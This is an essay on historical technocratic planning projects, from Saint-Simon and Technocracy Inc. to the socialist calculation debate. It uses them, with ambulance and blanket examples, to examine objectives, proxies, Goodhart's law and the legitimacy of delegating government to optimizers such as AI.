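# What past technocratic and cybernetic planning projects reveal about delegating governance to optimizers

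## What it means to let an optimizer govern

Technocracy is rule by technical experts in place of elected politicians. People have proposed forms of it for about two hundred years. Engineers in France and the United States wanted to take over industry and then the state. Soviet planners set output for a whole economy, and American officials in the 1960s ranked government programmes by calculated cost and benefit. In the early 1970s, Chile's government tried to steer its factories using cybernetics, the study of systems that correct themselves by measuring their own results. A few years later, Chinese scientists used similar mathematics to argue for limiting families to one child. The newest proposals replace the expert with a machine. Scribner (2026), in *Joe Rogan's "crazy" idea for ending all wars*, reported the podcaster's hope that people will one day "farm off" the tasks of government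 to AI, including dealings with other countries. The campaigner Amy Kremer replied that AI is "a tool, not a governing authority."

All these schemes give power to an optimizer, which is a person, procedure or machine that searches for the option that makes a stated measure as large or as small as possible. This measure is called the objective, or objective function. A constraint is a limit that any acceptable plan must stay within, such as the amount of steel or labour available.

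### One ambulance, one road

A district can afford one ambulance and must decide where it should wait. Ninety people live at one end of a 10 km road and ten live at the other.

Suppose the planner decides to minimise the average distance between a resident and the ambulance. If the ambulance waits x km from the ninety, it is 10 − x km from the ten, and the average distance is (90x + 10(10 − x)) / 100, or 1 + 0.8x. This is smallest when x is zero, so the ambulance waits beside the ninety, the average is 1 km, and the ten live 10 km from help. Moving the ambulance towards the ten would always raise the average, because it would bring ten people nearer and leave ninety further away.

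Another planner minimises the longest distance instead. The larger of x and 10 − x is smallest at the midpoint, where everybody is 5 km away. The worst-off are half as far away as before, but the average distance is five times as long.

Both planners used the same map, headcount and method, and neither made an arithmetic mistake. They disagree about what the ten are owed. In this example, that is the political choice, and each planner made it by writing down an objective before calculating anything.

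Constraints can carry values too. A council might insist that nobody live more than 8 km from the ambulance and then minimise the average distance, which puts the ambulance 2 km from the ninety and makes the average 2.6 km. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, call such limits "values-driven constraints". They also observe that the list of options being compared presumes a decision-maker with a certain degree of control, and so passes over "thorny questions about who is in control". The limit of one ambulance is a budget that somebody set, although it looks like a plain fact about the district.

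The best sites for Norway's air ambulance helicopters depend on how plans are scored. *Introducing fairness in Norwegian air ambulance base location planning* (Jagtenberg, Vollebergh and colleagues, 2021) assumed no existing bases and computed the best sites for eight, scoring each plan by the chance that a helicopter would reach residents of the country's 428 municipalities within 45 minutes. Maximising the average chance left 13 municipalities with no chance and the northernmost part of the country uncovered. Maximising the product of everyone's chances, which is zero if any one person's chance is zero, gave every municipality some chance.

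But the objective did not always matter. When the researchers asked which one or two of Norway's twelve existing bases to move, the answer was the same under the average objective and a strongly inequality-averse one. When they started from an empty map, the choice of objective made more difference when there were few bases to place.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

People want an ambulance nearby because they want to survive a heart attack. Distance is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for survival. Norway's 45-minute threshold, taken from a government white paper, is also a proxy. The helicopter model gives full credit for an arrival at 44 minutes and none for an arrival at 46, although no patient's chances drop sharply between the two.

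Planners have to use proxies, but problems start when they try to optimize them. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Strathern with the best-known version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once somebody uses it to judge or to choose.

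Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four ways in which this happens, and an ambulance service could suffer all of them:

- **Regressional.** A ministry that rewards the station with this year's fastest times partly rewards luck. Every inexact measure contains noise, and the top of any ranking collects it. No choice of measure avoids this one entirely.
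- **Extremal.** A relationship that holds in the ordinary range can break outside it. Quicker arrival saves lives until crews drive fast enough to crash.
- **Causal.** Rich districts may have both quick ambulances and good hospitals. Buying quicker ambulances for a poor district will then do less for survival than the statistics promised.
- **Adversarial.** Crews who know the target can write down an earlier arrival time. This is gaming, meeting a target on paper in ways that defeat its purpose, and Soviet factories and English hospitals both practised it.

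*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that optimizing a proxy more strongly need not reduce performance on the real target, and that the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the setting. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes part of that dependence precisely by treating the proxy as the true goal plus an error. If very large values of the goal are more common than very large errors, the top-scoring options are mostly good, and searching harder still helps. As very large errors come to outnumber very large goal values, more of the top scores result from error, and searching harder first stops helping and eventually does harm.

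The optimizer's power also matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within a formal model of AI agents, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy brings about catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. In the same model, a suitable proxy can still improve on present performance, however little information it contains, if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. A crude target might therefore do some good in a planning office with adding machines but a great deal of harm when pursued by a much more capable optimizer.

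### Finding the means and settling the ends

Supporters and critics of technocracy often treat two claims as one. The weak claim is that people should choose their goals politically and let experts or machines work out how to reach them. The strong claim is that good enough optimization makes it unnecessary to argue about goals.

Mild forms of the weak claim are ordinary practice. For example, a legislature tells a central bank to keep inflation low and lets the bank set the interest rate. In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) examines an extreme form through a thought experiment about a "magical decision box" that turns goals and constraints into policies. In the thought experiment, rigorous tests show that the box outperforms human experts, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra concludes that the political objections to using the box fail,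 provided that people keep control of society's direction and fundamental goals and have mechanisms for control and backup.

That proviso is harder to meet than it looks, because technical work involves choices about ends. When Jagtenberg's team assumed that helicopter response times vary more from flight to flight, their model moved bases towards densely populated areas. A statistician would consider that a modelling assumption that parliament need not review, but a family in the far north might disagree. Sætra grants that technical issues are political too.

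The strong claim has serious arguments behind it, though it sounds absurd when stated plainly. Politics is slow. Officials charged with the public interest pursue their own, and even the honest ones can take in only so much information. If power corrupts, a machine that it cannot corrupt has an advantage over any politician. Sætra collects most of these arguments, along with the belief that most problems turn out to be technical once people understand them properly, but he declines to reduce political values to calculation.

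The best support for that belief comes from the economist Milton Friedman. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, first published in 1953, Friedman (1966) judged that disinterested citizens in the West disagree about economic policy mostly because they predict different consequences, and much less because they hold different basic values. His example is the minimum wage. Supporters and opponents both want everyone to earn a living wage, but supporters predict that a legal minimum will reduce poverty, while opponents predict that it will increase poverty by putting people out of work. Better economics could in principle settle which prediction is right. If most political disagreements are of this kind, a machine that predicts well would resolve most of them, and the rest might not seem to justify keeping a parliament.

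Friedman's claim was weaker, since he allowed that two people can agree on everything a law will do and still disagree about whether to pass it. His judgement also covers only disinterested citizens, and much of politics is between people who stand to gain and people who stand to lose. The hundred residents on the road have no factual dispute, because they all know every distance, but the ten still want the ambulance moved.

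A defender of the strong claim can answer that the machine should find out what everyone wants and satisfy those wants as fully as possible. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, rejects this "optimizing mindset" as too thin an account of what people owe each other. Even if the account is adequate, the machine still needs a rule for combining different people's wants. In the Norwegian model, the rule depends on a number between 0 and 1 that expresses aversion to inequality. At 0 the computer maximises the average, and close to 1 it behaves almost as if it were maximising the product. Flight data can't determine the right setting. Jagtenberg and colleagues write that it depends on how much one is willing to give up for fairness, and they expect countries to answer differently.

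So the strong claim fails in principle. How badly it fails in practice depends on how often rival objectives lead to different recommendations, and its defenders can fairly point to the Norwegian bases that would move to the same place under either objective.

### Three questions for every case

*Could the planner know enough?* The ambulance planner may have a perfect map but not know, as the residents do, that the road floods in March or that most of the ten are over eighty. The oldest argument against central planning is about this kind of local knowledge, the facts about particular times, places and wants that people know but often cannot report.

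Even a planner who knows everything can choose an objective that doesn't express what people want. The planner might use a proxy that stops tracking the real goal once the system optimizes for it, leave out something people care about, or serve the majority when the community meant to look after a minority.

*Did those governed accept the decision-maker, and could they correct or remove it?* This question concerns legitimacy, the acceptance that a decision-maker has the right to decide. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, finds two sources of legitimacy in Abraham Lincoln's formula for democracy. Government "by the people" earns obedience through its inputs, because decisions come from citizens' expressed preferences, and government "for the people" does so through its outputs, because the state solves problems that citizens cannot solve individually, through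 markets or through voluntary cooperation.

Each source has a weakness. Seeking everyone's consent can prevent any solution. A majority vote gives the losers a reason to obey only if the majority gave some weight to their welfare. If the hundred residents vote, for example, the ninety win. Good results justify power only while something stops the people who hold it from using it for themselves. Scharpf therefore counts individual rights, independent courts and the accountability of office-holders among the requirements of output legitimacy.

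An unelected optimizer's authority has to rest mainly on its results, and so on other people's ability to check those results and act on what they find. That may be difficult with AI. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a comparison by Bertsou and colleagues, who find that AI offers the same prospect of efficient, evidence-based decisions as human experts do, but can make those decisions harder to understand, question and hold to account. People may also welcome a planner they have no means of dismissing. Removal is the main difficulty with a handover, the proposal that people deliberately give AI lasting authority over government, because lasting authority is by its nature hard to take back.

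### What old cases can show

Nobody can rerun the Soviet economy with better computers. Friedman wrote that social scientists must mostly rely on "experiments" that happen to occur, which are abundant but hard to interpret. A coup ended Chile's project, so we don't know whether it would have worked. Soviet planners and the Chinese advocates of the one-child policy served dictatorships, so a bad result may reflect the planning, the dictatorship or both. Looking for the same failure in different settings partly addresses this problem. If factory managers under Stalin and hospital managers in a democracy cheat on their targets in similar ways, dictatorship cannot be the whole explanation.

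The selection of cases is also a problem, because people probably remember planning disasters better than planning successes. Historians are more likely to study a famine or a collapsed ministry than a well-run water board. In *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, Moravcsik and Sangiovanni relay Scharpf's observation that all advanced industrial democracies delegate widely, in constitutional adjudication, central banking, criminal prosecution and technical administration. Much of this delegation works well enough to attract little attention.

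Some plans failed because no computer of the time could do the calculations, and we can learn little about AI from those failures. But weak computers also limited the damage a planner could do with a bad objective, and a stronger optimiser would not have that limit.

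## Engineers who wanted to abolish politics, 1820s to 1940s

Henri de Saint-Simon, a French count who lived through the Revolution, thought that France honoured the wrong people. In 1819 he asked readers to imagine that the country had suddenly lost its best people in the sciences and trades, including fifty physicists, fifty ironmasters and two hundred farmers. *What Goods Do The Political Elites Really Manufacture?* (2015) reprints this passage in English. Saint-Simon then imagined that France had instead lost thirty thousand notables, among them princes, ministers and judges. He argued that the first loss would cripple the country, while the second would cause sorrow but little harm, because plenty of people could fill the empty places. A court tried him over the comparison and acquitted him.

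Saint-Simon had once been warier of giving scientists power. In *Letters from an Inhabitant of Geneva to His Contemporaries* (1803), he proposed that the public support the best scientists and artists by subscription, on condition that they took no government posts. He warned that new ideas usually come mixed with false ones, and that inventors who had their way would often apply both. His later writings gave experts a much larger role. *Industrie et régénération sociale* describes the society he foresaw as a reign of scientists, artists and, above all, industrialists. According to New Advent, he wanted "no more governors to command", only administrators who would direct society as one large industrial association.

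### The administration of things

Saint-Simon is famous for a slogan he did not write. Kafka's *The Administration of Things* traces it to Saint-Simon's secretary, the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in the 1820s that "the government of things replaces that of men". Comte used "things" to mean roughly the facts of the matter. Scientists would discover the laws by which societies develop, and those laws would determine what a government should do at each stage. Comte opposed arbitrary power, and he thought a democracy could be as arbitrary as a king. If society as a whole made the laws, he wrote, the disadvantages "would become greater than ever". He expected little dissent from the scientists' findings because he thought nobody sane would knowingly revolt "against the nature of things".

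Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, credited the idea to Saint-Simon in *Anti-Dühring* (1877) but gave it a different meaning. He argued that the state exists so that one class can hold down another. Once society as a whole owned the factories, there would be no class left to hold down. Then, he wrote, "the government of persons is replaced by the administration of things", and the state "dies out". The "things" were products and machines. As Kafka points out, Engels saw no special need for experts, because he assumed that workers would know how to run what they owned.

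Comte thought that ignorance caused political conflict, Engels thought that class did, and both thought that people could remove the cause. But well-informed neighbours of the same class can still disagree about where their one ambulance should wait. In a 1958 lecture that Kafka quotes, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin said, "Where ends are agreed, the only questions left are those of means." Neither Comte nor Engels gave a good reason to expect people to agree on ends.

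The French sociologist Raymond Aron made the more practical objection that "if you want to administer all objects you must control all individuals". A railway timetable schedules trains, but whoever draws it up also decides who works on Sunday nights and which village loses its station, and the timetable only works if people follow it.

### Veblen's soviet of technicians

In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), the American economist Thorstein Veblen based the case for engineers taking over on how industry was run, rather than on laws of history. He argued that engineers already did the work of running industry and knew how to run plants at full capacity, but business owners held output down to whatever level brought the most profit. Owners could do this because they employed the engineers and could dismiss them.

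Veblen's remedy was a "soviet of technicians" (soviet is Russian for "council"). A small executive of engineers, advised by economists, would allocate materials, power and labour, and control transport and the distribution of goods. It would cancel absentee ownership, by which Veblen meant the ownership of industrial property by people who don't work with it. Nobody trained in big business could hold a responsible post, because such people would keep judging production by its profits. If the owners refused to go, the engineers could strike, and he reckoned they could halt the country's industry within a few weeks.

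Veblen had little evidence that engineers would do better than businessmen. Output per worker had risen during the First World War, when businessmen ran the government's industrial boards, and he attributed this to their having less time to interfere with production. But a war also guarantees buyers for nearly everything a factory can make, which might raise output under any management.

Veblen opened the chapter on the soviet by promising to show that there "need be no fear, and no hope" of a revolution, although many readers took the book as a serious forecast of one. He described engineers as loyal employees whom unions distrusted and the public regarded as "over-specialized cranks" in need of supervision by a sensible businessman. He thought that striking engineers would achieve only a spell of hardship without "the tolerant consent of the population at large" and active support from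 transport and industrial workers. Even a successful soviet would need to keep providing for people's material welfare to hold the workers' support, so its legitimacy would rest on results. The workers could not vote out a failing council, although they could stop work, as the engineers had done.

### A government modelled on the telephone company

The word "technocracy" appeared in 1919, when William H. Smyth, a Californian engineer, used it for a system in which the people would still rule, with scientists and engineers as the servants who carried out their wishes. Howard Scott, who made the word famous, valued popular rule less. In 1919 he formed the Technical Alliance, a group of scientists and engineers in New York, to survey North America's energy use. It broke up in 1921 with the survey unfinished. Scott returned to the subject during the Depression and founded Technocracy Inc. with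 the geophysicist M. King Hubbert in 1933.

The fullest account of what the Technocrats wanted is Technocracy Inc.'s *Technocracy Study Course* (1934), a manual for local study groups. It begins by explaining the Depression. When thousands of small workshops made each product, one closure hardly mattered. By the 1930s, for many goods, a dozen large plants could supply the whole continent, and the same financial pressures could shut all of them at once. Machines had also replaced so much labour that wages could no longer buy what the factories could make. The Technocrats believed that these trends would force a change of system, and that "whether we as individuals, may prefer that goal or some other is irrelevant."

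The Technocrats' new system, the Technate, would cover all of North America and employ everyone who worked there. It would be divided into between 50 and 100 Functional Sequences, each running an entire industry or service, such as transport, textiles, education or public health. Five special Sequences would handle research, foreign relations, the armed forces and police, regional coordination, and "social relations", meaning courts without lawyers or juries. The Technocrats also proposed to abolish states, provinces and national borders and to divide the continent along lines of latitude and longitude. New York became division 7340, after the 73rd meridian and the 40th parallel, but the division's western edge, the 74th meridian, split the city by cutting through Manhattan and Brooklyn.

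The directors of all the Sequences, about a hundred people, would together form the Continental Control, which had the last word on everything. The *Technocracy Study Course* sets out how people would reach it:

- Superiors would fill ordinary jobs by appointment and correct their mistakes by demotion or transfer.
- When a Sequence needed a new director, the officers one rank below would nominate candidates from inside the Sequence, and the Continental Control would pick one.
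- The Continental Control would choose the chief executive, the Continental Director, from among its own members. A two-thirds majority could overrule the Director's decisions or, after bringing charges, remove the Director.
- Everyone would otherwise keep their post until retirement, death or transfer.

With a Control of a hundred, 67 directors could dismiss the chief executive, while the rest of the continent's population had no power to dismiss anyone. Temple (1944), attacking the plan from the side of organised labour, called it "techno-autocracy" and said that directors would hold unlimited power for life, subject only to the council that had appointed them. That is a little unfair, since the plan provides for retirement and transfer, but Temple was right that every check lay inside the hierarchy. The Technocrats thought one of these checks was enough to discourage folly, namely that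 directors, unlike legislators, would have to carry out their own decisions.

The technocrats offered the Bell telephone system as proof that such an organisation could work. Some 300,000 people, appointed from above, designed, built and ran a network that could connect a caller to the other side of the continent in a minute or two. The chief engineer was not elected, and engineers decided how to wire a circuit by trying the alternatives and keeping the one that worked best, rather than by voting.

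The example supports the weak claim of technocracy, that experts should find the means to ends that other people have set. Bell's engineers had a clear objective, to connect calls, and anyone who picked up a receiver could tell whether they had met it. The government of a continent has no such objective. It must decide how much telephone service to give up for more hospitals, and a technical test cannot settle that. Bell's staff could also resign, its customers could cancel, and both could take the company to court. Under the Technate, the same organisation would have run the courts, the police and every other employer. Some recent proposals to give government to AI similarly compare the state to a service provider.

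### Redesigning the streetcar

In 1938 Technocracy Inc. promised that under its system there would be "no place for Politics or Politicians". Scott explained how this could work with a favourite story about crowded streetcars, whose passengers used to ride on the outside, fall off and get hurt. A streetcar with no outside platform prevents this. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) recounts Scott's point that a better design protected passengers where laws, policing and education had failed.

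This is often excellent advice. A guard on a saw prevents more injuries than a warning sign, without punishing anyone. But the streetcar story is persuasive because everybody already agrees that passengers shouldn't fall off. It also leaves out the people who rode outside because there was no room inside. If the new car carries fewer passengers, some of them will have to wait for the next one, and somebody has decided that their safety is worth the extra wait. The city might run more cars, but it would have to find the money. The history is also doubtful, since financial pressure arguably did more than responsible engineering to make streetcars safer.

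### Energy instead of money

The Technocrats wanted to abolish money because they thought it caused the breakdowns they had described. They argued that when people save money, goods go unsold and factories close. They also argued that people win money from each other until a few can buy control of the whole system. They proposed to replace money with energy certificates, which every adult would receive as an equal income.

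The accounts would run in two-year periods, long enough to include the growing season of Cuban sugar cane. At the start of each period, the Continental Control would decide how much energy the continent could use. It would set aside what it needed for roads, schools, hospitals and other common purposes, and divide the rest equally among adults. In the *Study Course*'s example, if the remainder came to 100,000 kilogram calories per person per day, that would be each person's income. The price of each good would be the energy used to make it.

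Only the named holder could use a certificate, so nobody could steal it, give it away or use it as a bribe. Unspent allotments would lapse after two years. The Technocrats denied that this would leave warehouses full of unwanted goods. If the allotment was equivalent to four billion tons of coal and people used only three billion, they argued, the remaining billion would stay in the ground.

The certificates would also record who bought what. Their colour would show whether the holder was too young to work, working or retired, and a diagonal stripe would show the holder's sex. They would carry a number for the holder's job and the name of the area where he or she lived. At each sale, a clerk would punch in the item and its energy cost and send the certificate to a central office. With these records and round-the-clock inventories of production, the directors could see what people of each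 age, sex, occupation and region were consuming, and adjust production to match.

The Technocrats were proud that energy cost had "no value connotations whatsoever". This was a weakness, because energy accounting describes a limit on production but includes no objective for choosing what to produce. Suppose that a pair of work boots and a brass umbrella stand each take 50,000 kilogram calories to make, and that a town has a million kilogram calories to use. It could make twenty pairs of boots, twenty umbrella stands or ten of each. All three plans use the same energy, so the accounts give no reason to prefer one to another. Telling the planners to use as little energy as possible would not help, because the plan that uses the least energy is to make nothing.

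The Technocrats answered that production would be "geared to the rate of consumption". If people took eighteen pairs of boots and two umbrella stands, the factories would make more boots. This would work for goods already in the shops and in plentiful supply. Planners would then learn what to make from shoppers' choices, and the energy figure would measure only the energy used to meet them.

The system would work much less well in a shortage. Suppose eighteen people want boots, but there is only enough leather for eight pairs. The first eight people in the queue would get them. The records would show eight pairs made and eight taken, but not that ten people went home without boots, or which of them needed boots for work. A shop using money would raise the price, and some people would decide that their old boots would do. Under Technocracy, this would not have favoured the rich, which is the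 usual objection to it, because everyone would have had the same income. But the price could not rise, because it was based on the energy cost of making the boots, which changes only when the production method does.

Scott's followers would have replied that there would be no shortages, because they expected the average allotment to exceed what an average adult could consume. But plentiful energy does not make everything plentiful. An operation may use less energy than a long car journey, but surgeons are scarce, so a hospital still has to decide which patients to treat first. The set-aside for common purposes raises the same problem. Citizens could not use their certificates to choose between a road and a hospital, so the Continental Control would have to choose for them. Economists in Europe were already disputing whether any planner could manage an economy without prices.

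### Seven months of fame

On 16 June 1932 the New York Times became the first influential newspaper to report on Scott's ideas. Factories stood idle while people went hungry, and a group of engineers with a committee at Columbia University seemed to know why. Technocracy was soon on front pages across the country, and study groups formed in the United States and Canada. For a few months technocracy attracted more attention than socialism, communism or any other plan for ending the Depression.

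Critics began to attack Scott and the research, and on 13 January 1933 he tried to answer them in a nationwide radio address from the Hotel Pierre in New York. Some listeners found it confusing and dull. Newspapers and businessmen responded with ridicule, and the American Engineering Council, which represented the engineers who were supposed to take power, accused the Technocrats of using "questionable data". The Columbia committee split the same month. One part, under the writer Harold Loeb, became the Continental Committee on Technocracy and collapsed in October 1936. Scott led the other, Technocracy Inc., though the movement's own account, in *The Words and Wisdom of Howard Scott*, dates its formation to March.

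Technocracy Inc. survived and grew more peculiar. Its officials wore grey suits, and members saluted Scott in public. It predicted that the price system would collapse in 1937, and then that it would collapse before 1940. Canada banned the organisation in 1940 over its opposition to the war, and police arrested members that October. The government lifted the ban in 1943, by which time Technocracy Inc. was supporting the war effort and calling for total conscription. After the war, members drove a convoy of grey cars from Los Angeles to Vancouver. In *Silicon Valley's attempts to self-police are anti-democratic. They're also not new*, Wythoff describes another gathering in 1948, when members converged on San Francisco Bay to persuade the public to leave decisions to technological experts. Membership then fell steadily as members tired of increasingly vague forecasts of collapse.

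### Why the movement declined

Some historians think Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal drew away the movement's support. Roosevelt's government offered jobs, relief and some economic planning, and people could have these without giving up their vote. But the decline began before Roosevelt took office in March 1933, as the press had turned on Scott that January. The New Deal can better explain why interest did not revive later in the decade, when millions of Americans were still out of work.

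The historian William Akin rejects the New Deal explanation and argues that the movement declined because its leaders never developed a workable political theory for achieving the change they wanted. Technocracy Inc.'s manual supports this. The organisation told members that the continent would have to choose between abundance and chaos "within the next few years", and that they should be ready to take over when the price system failed. In the meantime they were to study, recruit and give talks. According to the manual, the organisation would turn into a government "spontaneously" as it grew. It could not easily run candidates for office after telling members that politics was useless, and it had not organised the engineers' strike that Veblen described. So it waited for a collapse, and waiting became harder to justify with each year that none came.

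Akin's explanation seems the stronger of the two because it accounts for both the movement's failure to use the enormous attention it received in 1932 and its slow decline afterwards. The New Deal still mattered, because the movement depended on collapse and an elected government was starting to make life more bearable.

The episode is some evidence that people judge a government's legitimacy partly by its results, since public interest in rule by engineers rose when elected politicians seemed helpless. But reading about a plan is very different from consenting to it, and Americans never voted on this one. We also cannot tell how much they were rejecting rule by experts and how much they were rejecting Howard Scott, whose data other engineers did not trust. A more persuasive leader with better data might have gained more support.

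The Technocrats never governed even a town, so we do not know how well their system would have worked. The boots and umbrella stands expose a gap in the design, but we cannot tell from them how much hardship it would have caused. In the winter of 1932, when factories were idle and people were hungry, getting goods to those who had none might have mattered more than producing exactly the right mix.

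## The debate over whether a planner can know enough, 1920 to 1945

The Technocrats wanted to count everything in energy instead of money, but Otto Neurath, an Austrian economist and philosopher, thought no single unit was enough. During the First World War he had watched governments run whole industries by counting shells, horses and tons of grain, and he concluded that a peacetime economy could work the same way. A central office would keep statistics on materials, machines, labour, housing and health, and use them to draw up several plans in physical quantities. People or their representatives would then choose among the plans as wholes. In 1919 Neurath ran a planning office in Munich during Bavaria's revolution, but troops crushed the revolution within weeks and a court convicted him for his part in it.

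Neurath rejected a single unit because he believed some values cannot be measured on one scale. Suppose one plan burns more coal to spare workers effort, while another saves coal by making them work harder. The right choice depends on whether later generations will find other sources of power, and on how much the living owe to future people who might freeze without the coal. Neurath thought people would have to judge the two plans directly, because comparing their totals in money, hours or calories could not settle the choice.

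### Two ways to make a blanket

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, replied that planners without prices could not run a modern economy rationally. He granted that they could know exactly which goods people needed most. People could have money and trade consumer goods among themselves, and if smokers swapped one cigar for five cigarettes, the planners would learn something about demand. Nobody needs a calculation to decide whether they would rather have 1,000 hectolitres of wine or 500 of oil. But the planners would have no prices to help them decide how to produce what people want, because the state would own every mine and machine and nobody would buy or sell them.

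Suppose a mill has to make 1,000 blankets and its engineers know two methods that produce identical blankets. The first takes 400 hours of labour and 10 tons of coal, and the second takes 700 hours and 4 tons. The engineers can measure every input and still not know which method is cheaper, because the first saves 300 hours of labour and the second saves 6 tons of coal. The second is cheaper only if a ton of coal is worth more than 50 hours of labour.

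A manager in a market economy can use prices to choose between the two methods. If labour costs 1 crown an hour and coal costs 30 crowns a ton, the method that uses more coal costs 700 crowns and the other costs 820. If coal costs 70 crowns a ton, the totals are 1,100 and 980, and the manager should choose the method that uses less coal. The mill has to bid for coal against steelworks, railways and households, so the price roughly reflects what the coal is worth to them. Without bidding, the manager has no such price to use.

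Mises's example was a new railway, which would make some journeys cheaper but use up labour, iron, coal and machinery. The government could decide by edict whether to build it, but he thought the decision would rest "at best upon vague estimates". A farmer supervising one household could manage without prices because he can see production from beginning to end, but nobody can do that in an industrial economy, where most factories make things for other factories.

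Many Marxists proposed counting hours of labour instead. If a ton of coal takes 20 hours to mine, the method that uses more coal takes 600 hours in all and the other takes 780, so a planner would choose the first. The planner would make the same choice even if the country were about to run out of coal, as long as the last tons were no harder to dig. Mises made this objection using two goods that each take ten hours of labour, although one contains twice as much of a scarce raw material. He also saw no way, without a market, to decide how many hours of simple work equal an hour of skilled work.

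Mises concluded that socialism "is the abolition of rational economy", but his argument does not quite support this. He accepted that an economy in which nothing ever changed could keep using the methods it had inherited. He also accepted that planners might work out what a machine is worth by asking which needs would go unmet without it, but he denied that they could express the answer in a common unit. An Italian economist had described such a unit twelve years earlier.

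### A ministry with equations

Enrico Barone published his article on the subject in 1908, but most English readers first met it in Pierson, Mises and colleagues (1935), *Collectivist Economic Planning*, a collection edited by Friedrich Hayek. Barone imagined a Ministry of Production that owns the country's land and capital and has abolished money. The ministry still has prices in the form of "equivalents", a list of the ratios at which people can exchange their work for goods, and one good for another.

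The ministry has to find the equivalent of every good and resource, the amount of each good to make and the method of making it. Barone gave it three main conditions to satisfy:

- The plan must not use more of any resource than exists.
- The equivalent of each good must equal the cost of the resources in it. If a blanket takes *h* hours of labour and *c* tons of coal, then blanket = (*h* × labour) + (*c* × coal), where each word stands for the equivalent of one unit.
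- Every good must use the method that makes this cost as low as possible.

The cost condition follows from asking whether one more blanket would be an improvement. If people value it at 3 and the labour and coal in it would be worth only 2 elsewhere, the ministry should make it, and should keep making blankets until the two values are equal. Barone counted as many independent equations as unknowns and took this to mean that the problem had a definite answer. The equations were also the same as those for a perfectly competitive market, so a socialist state that wanted the best use of its resources would have to bring back prices, wages, rent and interest, "though maybe with other names".

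*Enrico Barone's 'Ministry of Production'* remarks that economists have cited Barone's article much more widely than they have read it. They usually cite it as proof that efficient planning is possible in theory, but Barone was more interested in why the ministry could not work out an efficient plan by calculation alone. He thought that if the methods of production were fixed, solving the equations for such a plan would be "gigantic" work but not impossible. However, the ministry could discover the cheapest methods only by experimenting on the scale of whole enterprises, many of which would fail.

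In 1935 Hayek put more emphasis on the size of the calculation. He argued that planners would have to treat each machine as a separate item, because its usefulness depends on its wear and location. They would also need to know how much of every good people would buy at every possible combination of prices. This would leave them with hundreds of thousands of simultaneous equations, which nobody could solve in a lifetime with the means of the day. They would have to solve them again whenever circumstances changed.

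### Lange's trial and error

In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936), the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed a way to reach the answer without solving the equations. A central planning board announces a price for each resource, and the first prices can be random. Managers of state enterprises and ordinary consumers treat these prices as fixed and decide what to buy and sell. The board then raises the price of anything in shortage, lowers the price of anything in surplus, and repeats the process. According to the economist Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to Mises's essay, managers must produce as cheaply as they can and choose their output so that the cost of one more unit equals its price.

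To see how this would work for the mill, suppose wages stay at 1 crown an hour and the board first guesses that coal should cost 30 crowns a ton.

| | Price of coal (crowns per ton) | Tons that users want | Tons that mines offer | Cheaper way to make 1,000 blankets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 30 | 1,100 | 300 | 10 tons, 400 hours |
| After round 1 | 80 | 600 | 800 | 4 tons, 700 hours |
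| After round 2 | 70 | 700 | 700 | 4 tons, 700 hours |

At 30 crowns, users want 800 tons more than the mines offer, so the board raises the price to 80. Users then use less coal and the mines open poorer seams, which leaves 200 tons unsold. The board cuts the price to 70, and supply matches demand. The mill's manager has switched to the method that saves coal without knowing why coal was scarce. The board found the price by responding to a shortage and then a surplus, without asking anyone how much coal they would buy at every possible price.

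Under Lange's system, the planning board would not need much of the data Hayek listed. The system also answers Mises's objection, because a manager can still compare costs even when the state owns the mines. Lange thought it would improve on capitalism because nobody would draw an income from owning capital, and the board could plan investment over longer periods than private investors do. He suggested that the board put up a statue of Mises for making socialists see the need for proper accounts.

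The example is simpler than real life because only one price changes. When coal becomes more expensive, so does steel, and some households look for firewood instead, so the board would have to revise those prices too. Hayek had already objected in 1935 that a change in almost any price requires changes in hundreds of others. Markets have the same difficulty, but thousands of sellers can revise their own prices at the same time. A board also needs standard goods, because it can post a price for a ton of coal much more easily than for a worn loom in a particular town.

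A harder problem is checking whether managers follow Lange's instruction to produce as cheaply as possible. Suppose one state trust runs all the mines and reports that a ton of coal costs 70 crowns to produce. The true minimum might be 50, but there is no competing mine to compare it with. Hayek wrote in Pierson and colleagues that the necessary cost "cannot be known unless there is competition". According to Kochanowicz, Hayek replied to Lange in 1940 by asking what would stop managers from cheating and arguing that checking their calculations would take an enormous bureaucracy. Mises had earlier doubted that salaried managers would take sensible risks, since they would not pay for the losses.

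The Soviet record does not settle whether Lange was right, because Soviet planners mainly gave factories output targets and did not let managers respond to prices that moved with shortages and surpluses.

### Hayek and the price of tin

By 1945 Hayek had a better argument against central planning than the number of equations a planner would have to solve. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asked readers to imagine that tin has become scarcer, perhaps because a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for it. In either case the price rises, and manufacturers use less tin. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise, so the users of those substitutes economise too. Tens of thousands of people make roughly the right adjustment, although hardly any of them know what happened and nobody has given an order.

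Prices work because they start from people with local knowledge, much of which is useful only for a short time. Hayek's examples include a shipper who fills the empty holds of tramp steamers and an estate agent who knows which properties are available this week. If a planner has to make the decision, somebody must first get that knowledge to the planner. In a market, the shipper can act on it himself, and the prices he offers and accepts pass on the part that matters to everybody else.

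In *Individualism and Economic Order*, Hayek (1948) wrote that his earlier essays on planning could be seen as applying the same idea, although he had not quite seen them that way at the time. This helps explain why people still disagree about what he proved. His writings contain three different claims about the planner's ignorance, and a faster computer would weaken one of them much more than the other two.

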